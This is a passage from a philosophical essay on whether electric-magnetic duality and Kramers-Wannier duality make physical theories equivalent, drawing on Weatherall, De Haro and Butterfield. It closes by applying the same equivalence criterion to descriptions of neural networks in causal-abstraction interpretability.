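2. The reading E is fixed in advance, and it applies to a field and to its dual alike.
3. D sends each field F to ⋆F.
4. For at least one F, a charged particle moves differently in F and in ⋆F. Hence E(D(F)) ≠ E(F) for that field, and E ∘ D ≠ E.
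5. A translation is a theoretical equivalence only if translating and then reading gives the same predictions as reading directly.

It follows that D is not a theoretical equivalence. The third premise is a definition, and the plates and the coil establish the fourth. The fifth is the prediction condition, which Weatherall takes from earlier work on equivalence. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore dispute the contents of W or the fixed reading. Defenders of duality mostly reject the fixed reading, arguing that the predictions should be reinterpreted along with the fields.

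The fourth premise requires only one field, so it can hold even though D sometimes changes no predictions. For example, a beam of polarised light might travel along the z-axis with its electric field along x and its magnetic field along y. D puts the electric field along y and the magnetic field along −x, which gives the original beam turned by 90° about its axis. An isometry connects the two beams, so they share an entry in W. No isometry connects the field between the plates with the field in the coil, because the quantity E² − c²B² in the table, where E is the electric field again, has the same value for every observer, and it is positive between the plates and negative in the coil.

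Weatherall concludes that the theory and its dual "cannot be theoretically equivalent". Taken literally, this goes further than the premises. The criterion requires only that some pair of functors satisfy both conditions, and if the dual theory has the same solutions and the same reading, the identity functor satisfies them trivially. D does not satisfy both, because someone who replaces every F with ⋆F and goes on reading the symbols as before has changed what the theory implies about electrons. That is enough for the claim that matters here, since a duality is a particular map and people cite that map as the reason for calling two descriptions the same.

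### If only energy could be measured

Suppose we remove the particle paths from W and keep only the stress-energy tensor. A reading E_T that assigns each field its stress-energy tensor satisfies E_T ∘ D = E_T. D then passes both conditions, and so does every other rotation in the family. The field between the plates and the field in the coil would count as equivalent.

This smaller W also arises in physics. In general relativity, a field curves spacetime through its stress-energy tensor, so *Classification of electromagnetic fields in general relativity and its physical applications* (2008) can construct different electromagnetic fields that share a single spacetime geometry. *Introduction to Einstein-Maxwell equations and the Rainich conditions* (2016) covers the converse, that curvature meeting certain conditions determines the electromagnetic field up to a duality rotation. An observer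 with only uncharged bodies who tracked their fall precisely enough could work out almost everything about the field except the angle θ. The physicists Charles Misner and John Wheeler built on this correspondence to describe gravity and electromagnetism in purely geometrical terms, which they called "already unified field theory".

According to *Geodesics of electrically and magnetically charged test particles in the Reissner-Nordström space-time* (2010), a charged particle near a black hole with both electric and magnetic charge moves on the surface of a cone, while an uncharged particle stays in a plane.

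So the verdict on D depends on W, but the choice of W isn't arbitrary. Ordinary matter consists of electrically charged particles, and Bliokh and colleagues note that coupling the field to such matter breaks the symmetry. The energy of the field between the plates has the mass of roughly thirty thousand hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, which is far too little to measure by its gravity. In practice a physicist would measure the energy by the field's effect on charges, which would also show whether the field was electric or magnetic. Leaving the paths out of W means ignoring the results of experiments that require only a battery and a vacuum tube.

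If W held only stress-energy tensors, an arrow from F to ⋆F would be as legitimate as the gauge arrows between potentials. But if W also includes the electron's path, the reading would have to assign the same prediction to two different motions to allow that arrow.

### Magnetic charge and Dirac's condition

The equations so far have contained no charges. With an electric charge density ρ, the divergence of the electric field becomes ∇·E = ρ/ε₀, while ∇·B remains zero. Applying D to the fields now gives ∇·B′ = −ρ/(ε₀c), which means that magnetic field lines would begin and end on the charges. This cannot happen in ordinary electromagnetism, so D turns a solution with electric charges into fields that do not satisfy the theory's equations.

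The remedy is to add magnetic charges, or monopoles, and magnetic currents. *Theoretical and Experimental Status of Magnetic Monopoles* gives the enlarged equations, which keep their form if one swaps the charges and currents along with the fields. These equations are useful even if monopoles don't exist, for instance in calculating how light spreads after passing through an aperture. *Magnetic monopoles* (Mitsou, 2026) recounts that Oliver Heaviside included magnetic charges when he rewrote Maxwell's equations in 1884, then set them to zero because nobody had observed any. Extensive searches since then have found none.

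Quantum mechanics puts a further constraint on them, which Paul Dirac discovered in 1931. Harvey derives it using a later method by Tai Tsun Wu and Chen Ning Yang. The field of a monopole with magnetic charge g points outwards with strength g/(4πr²) at distance r, so the total flux through a sphere centred on the monopole is g. Quantum mechanics uses the vector potential to describe an electron near the monopole. But the field of any single smooth potential has zero net flux through a closed surface, so one potential can't cover the whole sphere.

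Wu and Yang used one potential for the northern hemisphere and another for the southern. On the equator, where they meet, they differ by the gradient of gφ/2π, where φ is the longitude. This is a gauge transformation, so both give the same magnetic field. In quantum mechanics, though, a gauge transformation also shifts the phase of the electron's wave function, in this case by egφ/(2πħ), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One trip around the equator takes φ from 0 to 2π and changes the shift by eg/ħ. The wave function has to return to the value it started with, which it does only if this change is a whole number of full turns. Hence

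eg = 2πnħ,

where n is an integer.

If a single monopole exists anywhere, every electric charge must be a whole multiple of some smallest unit. A monopole would therefore explain why charge comes in whole units, which physicists otherwise have to take as given. The condition also makes the magnetic charge g large when the electric charge e is small. Mitsou puts the smallest magnetic charge at the equivalent of 68.5 electron charges, so a fast monopole would lose energy in matter about 4,700 times as quickly as an electron.

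By exchanging e and g, D turns a weak coupling into a strong one. Physicists measure the strength of the electric force between two electrons by a pure number, about 1/137. They calculate with it by adding successively smaller corrections, each involving a higher power of that number. For two monopoles the corresponding number is 68.5² times greater, or about 34, so the corrections would grow instead of shrinking. D therefore exchanges an easy calculation with a hard one. *Duality, Fundamentality, and Emergence* (2018) explains that Dirac's condition was the basis for the idea of a duality between weak and strong coupling, although the idea took its modern form only in quantum field theory.

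Dirac's condition also restricts the map. The quarter turn sends e to g and g to −e (in suitable units), so the product eg changes only in sign and remains a multiple of 2πħ. A rotation through an arbitrary angle mixes the two charges, and *Duality in supersymmetric N=2,4 gauge theories* notes that such a rotation does not preserve the condition.

### Beyond classical electromagnetism

Weatherall uses electromagnetism to argue only that at least one duality is not a theoretical equivalence. Electric-magnetic duality is the simplest case of *S-duality*, which relates certain quantum field theories at weak and strong coupling. Weatherall expects the result to hold for S-duality and other dualities of string theory, but doesn't argue for this.

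N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric theory that physicists conjecture to be dual to a theory of the same kind, gives some support for the expectation. In it, Wilson operators represent electric test charges and 't Hooft operators represent magnetic ones. *Quantum 't Hooft operators and S-duality in N=4 super Yang-Mills* (2009) found that the value of a circular 't Hooft operator at weak coupling exactly matches that of a Wilson operator in the dual theory at strong coupling. A magnetic probe in one theory thus agrees with an electric probe in the other, as with a monopole and an electron. But no known matter obeys this theory, so no actual instrument fixes how it should be interpreted, as electrons do for Maxwell's theory. The duality also lacks a full proof. De Haro and Cinti describe good evidence for the states of lowest energy but say that much remains to be shown for the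 rest, and *S-duality of boundary lines in N=4 SYM theories and supersymmetric indices* (2025) still treats the exchange of Wilson and 't Hooft operators as a conjecture.

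## Whether the predictions may be reinterpreted along with the fields

Weatherall argues by changing the field but not the electron used to test it. A defender of the duality can object that, when a theory has sources, D turns electric charges into magnetic ones, so anyone who replaces an electric field with a magnetic one should also replace the test electron with a monopole. Weatherall thinks this objection has merit, since it can seem inconsistent to transform the fields and their sources but not the test particles.

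### Swapping the test particle too

We can work out what force the new test particle should feel. Let E and B be the original fields and E′ and B′ their duals, so that E = −cB′ and B = E′/c. The force on a charge q becomes

q(E + v × B) = −qc(B′ − v × E′/c²).

The right-hand side is the force on a monopole. The magnetic field pushes on the monopole even when it is at rest, and the electric field acts on it only when it moves. A suitable monopole released inside the coil therefore accelerates just as the electron did between the plates. The smallest magnetic charge that Dirac's condition allows is 68.5 times too large for this, but a path depends only on the ratio of charge to mass, so a monopole with that charge would follow the electron's path if it were 68.5 times as heavy as an electron.

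The *dual reading* assigns these paths to the dual fields. With E now standing for the ordinary reading again, it is

Ẽ = E ∘ D⁻¹.

We read a field with Ẽ by undoing the duality and then applying the ordinary reading, E. For every field F, Ẽ(D(F)) = E(D⁻¹(D(F))) = E(F). Reading the dual field with Ẽ therefore gives the same predictions as reading the original field with E, so the prediction condition holds.

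The formula fits two different situations, though. In one, the words keep their meanings, and a real monopole accelerates through a real magnetic field in a coil. In the other, an electron is still between two charged plates, but "magnetic" now means the kind of field that pushes on resting electrons. Physicists call the first kind of change active and the second passive. The mathematics is the same for both, so they are easy to mix up. The motto of Butterfield's *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* is a remark by the mathematician Graeme Segal, who defies anyone to avoid confusing them.

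### A box with a display

Weatherall gives two answers to the proposal. In the first, he imagines a box that measures the electric and magnetic fields inside it, perhaps from the force on bodies of known charge and mass, and shows the values on a digital display outside. It will in general display different numbers for a field and for its dual. By a rough but natural standard, two theories differ empirically if someone could build a device that tells them apart, as this box does.

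A defender could ask for a second box that uses monopoles and displays for the dual field what the first box displays for the original. But Weatherall points out that an actual instrument can implement E or Ẽ, not both. If the change is active, a laboratory can already tell the plates from the coil with the first box alone, and could easily do so with both. If the change is passive, the second box is just the first with its display labels swapped.

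Weatherall's second answer is that Ẽ recovers the old predictions only by undoing the map. We may exchange the two fields, provided that "electric field" now means what "magnetic field" used to mean, "monopole" means what "point charge" used to mean, and so on for every other term.

Reinterpretation can also restore the predictions under maps that nobody would call dualities. Let S be the map that doubles every field. Maxwell's equations in empty space still hold after we apply S, but the predictions change because the force on every electron doubles. The reading E ∘ S⁻¹, which halves every value before interpreting it, restores the original predictions. We have only expressed the old fields in a unit half the size. The two descriptions are equivalent, just as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are, but this gives us no reason to think that a field and another twice as strong are the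 same field.

If every such re-reading were allowed, any two theories that met a sufficiently strict matching condition would automatically meet the prediction condition too. The theory of pollen grains would again be equivalent to the theory of share prices, because we could decide that "price" means position.

Weatherall doesn't conclude that the duality is trivial. D turns solutions of Maxwell's equations into solutions. This is a substantial fact about the equations, and it makes a complete and systematic reinterpretation possible.

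### Where a reading comes from

Weatherall presents an objection that he considers stronger, and credits it to the philosopher of physics Ben Feintzeig. Both answers assume that we have the reading E before we consider the dual theory, but equations don't come with a reading. Physicists learned what the symbols of electromagnetism stand for over a long period, by building instruments, trying out applications and connecting one set of laws to another. E is at best a summary of what they learned. Anyone who applies E to the dual equations is therefore stipulating a meaning for a theory that nobody has yet tried to use.

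Physicists who had started from the dual equations and tried to apply them to the world would have found plenty of electrons and no monopoles, and would very likely have settled on Ẽ. Weatherall accepts that this can make Ẽ a well-motivated choice, but replies that E and Ẽ are still different and that an experiment could distinguish electromagnetism from its dual.

Feintzeig's physicists would call the field between the plates magnetic and predict that an electron released there accelerates. They would call the field in the coil electric and predict that an electron released there stays at rest. They agree with us about both experiments and differ only in their words. The objection is a good defence of the passive change, but it doesn't make the plates and the coil equivalent, because these physicists also need two different descriptions for them.

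### The translation that always exists

When a theory and its dual have the same solutions and the same reading, the identity map trivially meets Weatherall's criterion. If we read the dual with Ẽ instead, D meets the criterion.

| First theory's reading | Second theory's reading | Translation | Predictions preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | identity | yes |
| E | E | D | no |
| E | Ẽ | D | yes |
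| E | Ẽ | identity | no |

One of the two translations works under each reading of the second theory, so the criterion counts the theories as equivalent under both. This consequence does not appear in Weatherall's paper, but it follows directly from the definition. Under a fixed reading, the electron rules out only D. The identity map can't support the claim that the plates and the coil are equivalent, because it pairs the field between the plates with itself.

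### Identical sentences or matching structures

De Haro starts by asking whether dual theories satisfy two older accounts of empirical equivalence. On the first, Quine's, two theories are empirically equivalent if they imply the same observation sentences for all possible observations at any place or time. Dual theories with their usual meanings fail this test, because one implies that an electron released at a certain spot will start to move and the other implies that it won't.

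The second account is Bas van Fraassen's. Some parts of each solution, the *empirical substructures*, are there to represent what can be observed. Two theories are empirically equivalent if every solution of one has a partner in the other whose empirical substructures are isomorphic to its own, and vice versa. (Van Fraassen counts only what people can observe with their unaided senses, a restriction that De Haro drops.)

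Isomorphic structures need not be identical, and De Haro argues that a duality supplies the isomorphism. Let d be the duality between two theories, and let i₁ and i₂ be their interpretations, which connect each theory with the phenomena it describes. De Haro looks for an *induced duality map*, d̃, that pairs the phenomena of the first theory with those of the second so that

i₂ ∘ d = d̃ ∘ i₁.

Translating a solution and then interpreting it must give the same phenomenon as interpreting it first and then applying the map d̃ to the result. If such a map exists, the duals pass van Fraassen's test.

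Weatherall's prediction condition is the special case in which d̃ is the identity. This is much stronger because it requires partners to have the same predictions, not just corresponding ones. If we apply the ordinary reading to both a field and its dual, d̃ has to pair an electron that accelerates with one that stays where it is.

To argue that van Fraassen's test is this permissive, De Haro uses one of van Fraassen's own examples. The example adds to Newton's theory the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at some constant velocity. Each choice of velocity gives a different theory, but van Fraassen counts them all as empirically equivalent because the motions in one are isomorphic to those in another. De Haro argues that we should treat dualities in the same way, since they preserve the states, quantities and dynamics that make up a physical theory.

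The example gives less support than it seems to. Adding the same velocity to everything leaves the distances between the planets unchanged, so astronomers in any of these universes would record the same numbers, and d̃ can be the identity on what they observe. D, by contrast, changes the electron's acceleration. De Haro notes that "isomorphic" has a definite meaning only relative to a given structure. D does not preserve the structure if it includes the fact that resting electrons respond to only one of the two fields.

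De Haro keeps Quine's test unchanged and changes the first theory by giving it a non-standard interpretation, built from the duality, so that it implies the observation sentences of the second. In electromagnetism this amounts to adopting Ẽ. De Haro sees no rule against reinterpreting the theory, since "nobody said that we had to stick to a single interpretation".

The main motive is scientific practice. At Brookhaven, physicists collided heavy nuclei to produce a quark–gluon plasma, a state of matter in which quarks and gluons are no longer bound into protons and neutrons. They could not calculate the ratio of its viscosity to its entropy density from the theory of the plasma, but an approximate duality let them calculate it from a black hole in five dimensions. De Haro thinks that such work would be philosophically unintelligible if dual theories could not be empirically equivalent.

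But a calculation of this kind requires only a reliable dictionary between the two descriptions. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, and the answer is correct because logarithms turn products into sums, even though a product and a sum are different things. Similarly, the success at Brookhaven is evidence that a map like d̃ exists, at least approximately, but the calculation did not require that map to be the identity.

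### A cold magnet and a hot one

De Haro's central example makes the difficulty vivid. The Ising model is a simplified magnet, a square grid with a *spin* at each point that is either +1 or −1. A pair of neighbours has energy −J if their spins agree and +J if they differ. Low temperatures favour agreement, and high temperatures scramble the spins. The behaviour depends only on

K = J/(k_B T),

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so a large K means a cold magnet. Physicists calculate most quantities of interest from the partition function

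Z(K) = Σ exp(K Σ σᵢσⱼ).

The inner sum runs over neighbouring pairs of spins, and the outer sum over every possible arrangement of the whole grid.

In 1941 Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found a relation between this function at low and high temperatures. For a very large grid of N spins,

Z(K)/(sinh 2K)^(N/2) = Z(K*)/(sinh 2K*)^(N/2), where sinh 2K × sinh 2K* = 1.

If K = 1, then K* ≈ 0.136, so the dual magnet is more than seven times as hot. Solving the model at either temperature also solves it at the other. If the magnet loses its magnetisation at only one temperature, that temperature must be its own dual, so sinh 2K = 1 and K ≈ 0.441. Kramers and Wannier obtained this value three years before Lars Onsager solved the model exactly.

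The two magnets are nevertheless very different. At K = 1 nearly all the spins point the same way and the average spin has a magnitude of about 0.999, while at K* ≈ 0.136 the average is zero. De Haro raises the objection that a thermometer should give different readings for a hot lattice and a cold one.

The reply is that this objection assumes an outside measurement that the theory doesn't describe. If the theory does describe the measurement, the duality translates the thermometer along with the lattice. De Haro compares this with special relativity, where two observers in relative motion disagree about the length of a body. A measuring rod can't settle the disagreement because the rod contracts too, so the two accounts are empirically equivalent.

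### Putting the thermometer inside the theory

The comparison with relativity works because measuring rods obey the same laws as the bodies they measure. If we set a table and a rod moving together, the table is still as many rods long as before, but if we set only the table moving, that number changes. So the reply requires the transformation to act on the instrument as well as on the thing measured, which is possible only if the theory describes the instrument.

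The Ising model contains spins but no thermometer. The surroundings, which the model leaves out, set its temperature. One could add a thermometer, but someone would then have to prove a duality for the enlarged system, because the relation between Z(K) and Z(K*) does not establish one. It is also hard to see how the two magnets could be indistinguishable if heat would flow from one to the other on contact.

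Measuring the spins themselves doesn't avoid the problem either. De Haro and Cinti explain that the duality pairs the magnetisation of one magnet with a different quantity in the other, a "dual magnetisation" that is zero when the spins are ordered and non-zero when they are disordered. So d̃ would have to replace a compass with an instrument that responds to disorder. In their 2025 account, the hot and cold lattices are duals that are not empirically equivalent on the usual interpretation. This is consistent with De Haro's earlier paper, according to which duals never have to be taken as empirically equivalent, but the emphasis has shifted from equivalence to inequivalence.

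The problem is worse for vacuum electromagnetism than for the magnet, because the theory contains no matter and so every instrument is outside it. If we add charged matter, D no longer turns solutions into solutions unless we also add monopoles.

Suppose a theory had both kinds of matter and D applied to all of it. We could then transform an entire laboratory. The electrons, the plates, the coil and Weatherall's box would all become their magnetic counterparts, and the display would show the same digits as before. Nobody living in that world could detect the difference, because their body would be made of transformed matter too. De Haro's reply succeeds in this case. One can then ask whether the original world and the transformed one are really two worlds, much as Leibniz and Clarke argued about moving the whole material world to another place.

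But even this doesn't make the plates and the coil alike. In the original laboratory, a resting electron accelerates between the plates but not in the coil. In the transformed laboratory, a resting monopole accelerates in the counterpart of the plates but not in the counterpart of the coil. So each laboratory contains two fields that behave differently from each other. The measuring-rod reply can at most show that two complete worlds are equivalent, but Weatherall compares two fields in one world.

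### Interpreting only what the duals share

We can also make duals agree by interpreting less of each. De Haro and Cinti call the structure that two duals share their *common core*, and everything else in each dual its specific structure. An *external interpretation* gives physical meaning to both kinds of structure. An *internal interpretation* gives physical meaning only to the common core, so both duals refer to the same things in the world.

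Quantum mechanics has an uncontroversial example. Physicists can write a particle's state as a function of position or of momentum, and the Fourier transform converts one into the other. The functions look different, but both represent the same abstract vector, just as two sets of map coordinates can represent the same location. We lose nothing by interpreting the vector and treating the choice of function as a convention.

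For electromagnetism, De Haro and Cinti combine the two fields into one field of complex numbers,

C = E/c + iB,

where E is the electric field again and i² = −1. Maxwell's four equations become two:

∇·C = 0,  ∇×C = (i/c) ∂C/∂t.

The second holds because its real part is the law for a changing magnetic field and its imaginary part is the law for a changing electric field. Applying D gives

C′ = E′/c + iB′ = B − iE/c = −iC.

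So the duality is a quarter turn in the plane of complex numbers, and the other duality rotations are turns through other angles. On the internal interpretation there is an electromagnetic field, but no fact about which part of it is purely electric or purely magnetic. That would depend on a choice of axes in the complex plane, and the common core doesn't include one. (De Haro and Butterfield's 2025 book on dualities instead builds the common core from the form of the theory that makes its agreement with relativity explicit.)

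This proposal differs from adopting Ẽ, which changes what the symbols mean. An internal interpretation instead leaves some of them without meaning. A reading I that covers only the common core has to satisfy I ∘ D = I. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* describes Weatherall's dual reading, Ẽ, as an internal interpretation, but Ẽ doesn't satisfy this condition because it still assigns different predictions to the field between the plates and the field in the coil.

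Weatherall distinguishes these options. He attributes the second to Nick Huggett, Christian Wüthrich and Keizo Matsubara, who count only the claims on which duals agree as physically significant. Mathematicians call this taking the quotient by the duality, or treating whatever the duality map connects as one thing. Weatherall doubts that any claims would remain in electromagnetism, but claims about the stress-energy tensor do, because duals agree on them.

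D leaves the tensor unchanged because every entry is built from products of a component of the complex field C with a component of its complex conjugate C*. The energy density, for instance, is ½ε₀c²|C|². D multiplies C by −i and C* by i, and (−i) × i = 1, so these products stay the same.

The quotient removes the force on an electron, because that force depends on the real and imaginary parts of C separately. The internal interpretation therefore has real content, but D preserves that content only because the content no longer includes the electron's path. Excluding the path is the same choice as removing the particle paths from W.

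De Haro and Cinti support their interpretation with an analogy to relativity, where observers in relative motion also divide one electromagnetic field into electric and magnetic parts differently. The analogy is imperfect because a moving observer redescribes the electron's motion along with the field, and both descriptions concern the same electron on the same path. In a world without monopoles, D comes with no matching redescription of the electron. De Haro and Cinti grant that it seems reasonable at first to say that electric and magnetic duals describe different situations, but they claim that one can imagine a possible world with no purely electric or purely magnetic states, in which the duals would be equivalent.

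### When there is nothing outside the theory

Everyone in this debate can agree that an internal interpretation is possible, but it is harder to say when someone is entitled to it. De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, gives a condition called *unextendability*. Roughly, the theory must describe its subject in full detail and must not be extendable to further phenomena. A weaker version allows extensions that leave the interpretation of the original subject unchanged.

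The condition exists because an extension may reveal a difference that does not appear in the smaller theory. Suppose a theory has a symmetry at low energies, and physicists decide that the states connected by the symmetry are the same. If a better theory shows that the symmetry fails at high energies and that the states behave differently there, they were wrong.

Quantum mechanics passes the weaker version, because position and momentum remain equally good ways of writing the state when new forces are added. Vacuum electromagnetism fails both versions, because adding electrons, its most familiar extension, breaks the duality and reveals a difference between the plates and the coil. So by De Haro's own condition, we are not justified in treating a field and its dual as equivalent in a world like ours. De Haro and Weatherall agree more about this example than their conclusions suggest.

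De Haro's 2021 paper holds that duals with their ordinary, external interpretations are empirically equivalent in van Fraassen's sense but not theoretically equivalent, because d̃ is not the identity. They would then be a case of underdetermination, though De Haro considers it harmless. Each dual implies the common core, so a cautious realist can believe the core and suspend judgment about the rest. In electromagnetism this caution would be excessive, since we can find out which of the two fields is present by releasing an electron from rest.

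Theories of everything are the difficult case because no instrument can be outside the world they describe. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* quotes Huggett, who argues that the differences between two dual theories of the whole world are hidden in a very strong sense, and that ordinary scientific reasoning should lead us to treat those differences as non-physical. According to De Haro, Huggett and Wüthrich apply this argument to string theory. They find it reasonable to think that string theory is unextendable, and conclude that its duals are physically equivalent. The argument doesn't help with the plates and the coil, because Huggett accepts that duals can be about different things when they describe only part of the world.

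Butterfield resists the conclusion even for string theory. He argues that duals can disagree in two ways. They may contradict each other about the same subject, like two theories that assign different velocities to the solar system. Or they may describe different subjects that happen to have the same structure, as with the hot and cold magnets. Using the duality to carry one theory's meanings over to the other would violate the intended meaning of the other theory's words.

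One of Butterfield's examples is a weight on a spring. Let x be its displacement, p its momentum, m its mass and ω its frequency in radians per second. The map

x ↦ p/(mω),  p ↦ −mωx

preserves the energy and the laws of motion, and applying it twice reverses the signs, just as D does. It turns each state of the weight into the state it will have a quarter of a cycle later. A weight at rest at full stretch becomes a weight rushing through the middle. If the first description is accurate now, Butterfield says, the second is "plain wrong", and this would remain tenable even if the spring were the only thing in the universe. He takes the same view of electromagnetism. If the electric field at some point has components (5, 4, 3) and the dual has a magnetic field there with components (−5, −4, −3), "that looks to be a physical difference".

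Butterfield defends this position as tenable but not compulsory. Someone who rejects it has to deny quidditism, the view that two possibilities can differ merely by an exchange of fundamental properties while the whole pattern of relations stays the same. The question seems open for an empty universe, but it doesn't arise in a universe with electrons and no monopoles, because exchanging the fields alone also changes the pattern of relations.

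According to De Haro, James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen's "cautious motivationalism" allows us to regard duals as equivalent only once somebody has given a coherent account of what both describe, which may not exist. Huggett and Wüthrich object that this is mere agnosticism, more cautious than their own position but less virtuous as a way of forming beliefs. De Haro takes a middle course, holding that we are "justified (but not obliged)" to treat the duals as one theory in two notations if the theories are unextendable and have an internal interpretation, and if we have an agreed philosophical account of what interpreting them involves.

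For fields in empty space, C is a good candidate for the account Read and Møller-Nielsen want. But once electrons are present, a field and its dual share too little for such an account to cover everything we can measure.

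## What a description of a network predicts

A physicist can tell the field between the plates from the field in the coil by releasing an electron. To tell two descriptions of a network apart, a researcher similarly needs a run of the network for which the descriptions predict different results. Whether such a run exists depends on how we derive predictions from a description and on which predictions we count.

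### An algorithm and its place in the network

Psychologists sometimes show a child two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike in one respect, that both match or both differ. A circle and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning face get the answer yes, because both pairs differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this task to ask what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The obvious algorithm compares the first two objects, compares the last two, and then compares the results:

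B₁ = [A₁ = A₂],  B₂ = [A₃ = A₄],  C = [B₁ = B₂].

Here A₁ to A₄ are the objects and C is the answer. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also treats algorithms as diagrams of input, inner and output nodes in which each node's value follows from earlier ones.

An algorithm on its own doesn't describe any particular network, so Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as a pair (S, τ). The circuit S is a part of the network with at least one path from input to output. The *mapping* τ converts the activations of chosen groups of neurons into values of the algorithm's variables. Every value must correspond to some possible activation, but some activations may have no corresponding value.

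Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate a mapping with a small hand-built network. Two neurons in its first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers representing the first two objects. Both neurons are at zero if the objects match, and exactly one is above zero if they differ. So the mapping sets B₁ to 1 when the two activations are equal and to 0 otherwise. One neuron would not be enough, because each is also at zero for some mismatches.

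A mapping goes from the network to the algorithm. We use it backwards to get a reading, which goes from a description to its predictions. For example, if the algorithm gives B₁ = 1 for some input, the description predicts that the two neurons will have equal activations on that input.

### Scoring one description

Researchers measure *circuit error* by running the circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and counting how often its answer differs from the full network's:

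circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σ [S(x) = g(x)],

where S(x) is the circuit's answer on input x, g(x) is the network's answer, and the sum runs over the n test inputs. A circuit that gives a different answer on 3 of 100 sentences has an error of 0.03. Another version compares the probabilities that the circuit and the network assign to each possible answer. Neither version involves the mapping, so circuit error tests where the computation happens but not what it is.

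A mapping is *consistent* if it fits the network's computation at every step. Take any variable A_j of the algorithm, together with its parents PA_j, the variables that determine its value. Starting from the activations for the parents, we can reach a value for A_j in two ways. We can run the network forward and then apply the mapping, or apply the mapping first and then follow the algorithm. The mapping is consistent if both routes always give the same value:

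τ_j ∘ NN = Alg ∘ τ_PA,

where NN is the network's step and Alg is the algorithm's. In the hand-built network, two matching objects leave both neurons at zero, which the mapping turns into B₁ = 1. Following the algorithm from A₁ = A₂ also gives B₁ = 1.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* adds interventions, in the form of activation patching. A researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and one variable of the algorithm, say B₁. In the run on the base, the neurons that correspond to B₁ get their activations from the run on the source, and the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm. The accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree:

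IIA = (1/N²) Σ [the algorithm's output after the swap = the network's output after the swap],

where N is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all N² choices of base and source.

A high score on outputs does not guarantee a high score here. Suppose each object is coded as 0 or 1, which gives 16 inputs and 256 choices of base and source. Suppose some neurons record whether the first two objects match, but no later part of the network uses them, because other neurons compute the answer directly from the four objects. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with this structure. Like the three-step algorithm, the network answers correctly on all 16 inputs. But a swap into the unused neurons never changes the network's answer, whereas the algorithm predicts a changed answer whenever base and source differ on whether the first two objects match. They differ in half of the 256 cases, so the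 accuracy for B₁ is 0.5.

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means that the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and a lower accuracy means that it is an approximation. Researchers cannot try every swap in a large model, so they test a random sample, and there may be exceptions even if the score on the sample is perfect. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the theory of causal abstraction, which inspired this score, requires a causal justification for leaving parts of the network out of a description, but the score as researchers now use it does not.

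### Accuracy is not equivalence

The equation for a consistent mapping resembles Weatherall's prediction condition, E₂ ∘ F₁ = E₁, since both require two routes to end in the same place. But the mapping equation relates a network to a description of it, so it holds when the description is accurate. Weatherall's condition relates two theories, which can satisfy it even if both are false. Likewise, two inaccurate descriptions of a network can make exactly the same wrong predictions. Two descriptions may also pass every test anyone has run but predict different results for an untried one.

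Sun and Toneva come closest to defining equivalence for interpretations of networks. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. They tried the method on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. On a scale where 1 means the method can't distinguish two interpretations, pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method therefore detects broad differences of approach, but it compares separate networks and uses neither a dictionary nor a list of predictions.

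No published work seems to apply Weatherall's condition to two descriptions of one network, so the application made here is new. Let E₁ and E₂ be the readings of the two descriptions, and let W be the set of results that we count. Let t be a dictionary that carries each statement of the first description into a statement of the second. The dictionary preserves predictions if

E₂ ∘ t = E₁.

The matching condition carries over too. The dictionary must be reversible, so that translating a statement and translating it back loses nothing.

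*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a simple example of two equivalent descriptions of one network. The network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Between input and output, two neurons store x₁ and x₂ along axes rotated by 20° from the neurons' own. Describing the network in terms of the individual neurons requires a complicated formula for the output. The description in terms of the rotated axes is simpler, because the values along them are x₁ and x₂, and the output is 1 when these add up to 2. Rotation loses no information, so we can recover either description from the other. The paper calls descriptions related in this way "equivalent (and inter-translatable)".

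The dictionary also has to translate interventions. When both inputs are 1, the neurons' values are about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the stored x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone, a researcher has to change both neurons, to about 0.34 and 0.94. "Set x₁ to 0" and "set the neurons to 0.34 and 0.94" are two names for the same physical operation, and both descriptions of the network predict the same output for it.

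### Which results to count

The smallest reasonable W contains only the network's outputs on the task's inputs. With this W, the three-step algorithm makes the same predictions as a table listing the right answer for each input. Someone who only wants to know how the network performs on those inputs can use either.

A larger W contains the outputs on all inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine that a child who has compared shapes and faces now sees arrows that point up or down. A child who has learned the general algorithm should cope with the arrows, but a table of answers about shapes and faces gives no prediction for them. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments on language models by Huang and others, in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model helped to predict the model's answers to unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies in a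 certain range might give the price in Turkish lira.

Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so a claim that a description is right about all inputs goes beyond the evidence. It can be easier to show that two descriptions agree. If both are explicit enough to give a prediction for any input, we may be able to prove that their predictions match without running the network.

W can also include outputs after interventions. The three-step algorithm and the description with idle neurons agree on all 16 inputs but disagree about half of the 256 swaps. (Circuit error already involves one very large intervention, the removal of everything outside the circuit.)

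Finally, W can include the intermediate values. Two researchers might agree that certain neurons are idle, meaning that no change to them affects the output, but disagree about whether those neurons record the first pair or the second. No output could settle this, but anyone with access to the model can check the activations.

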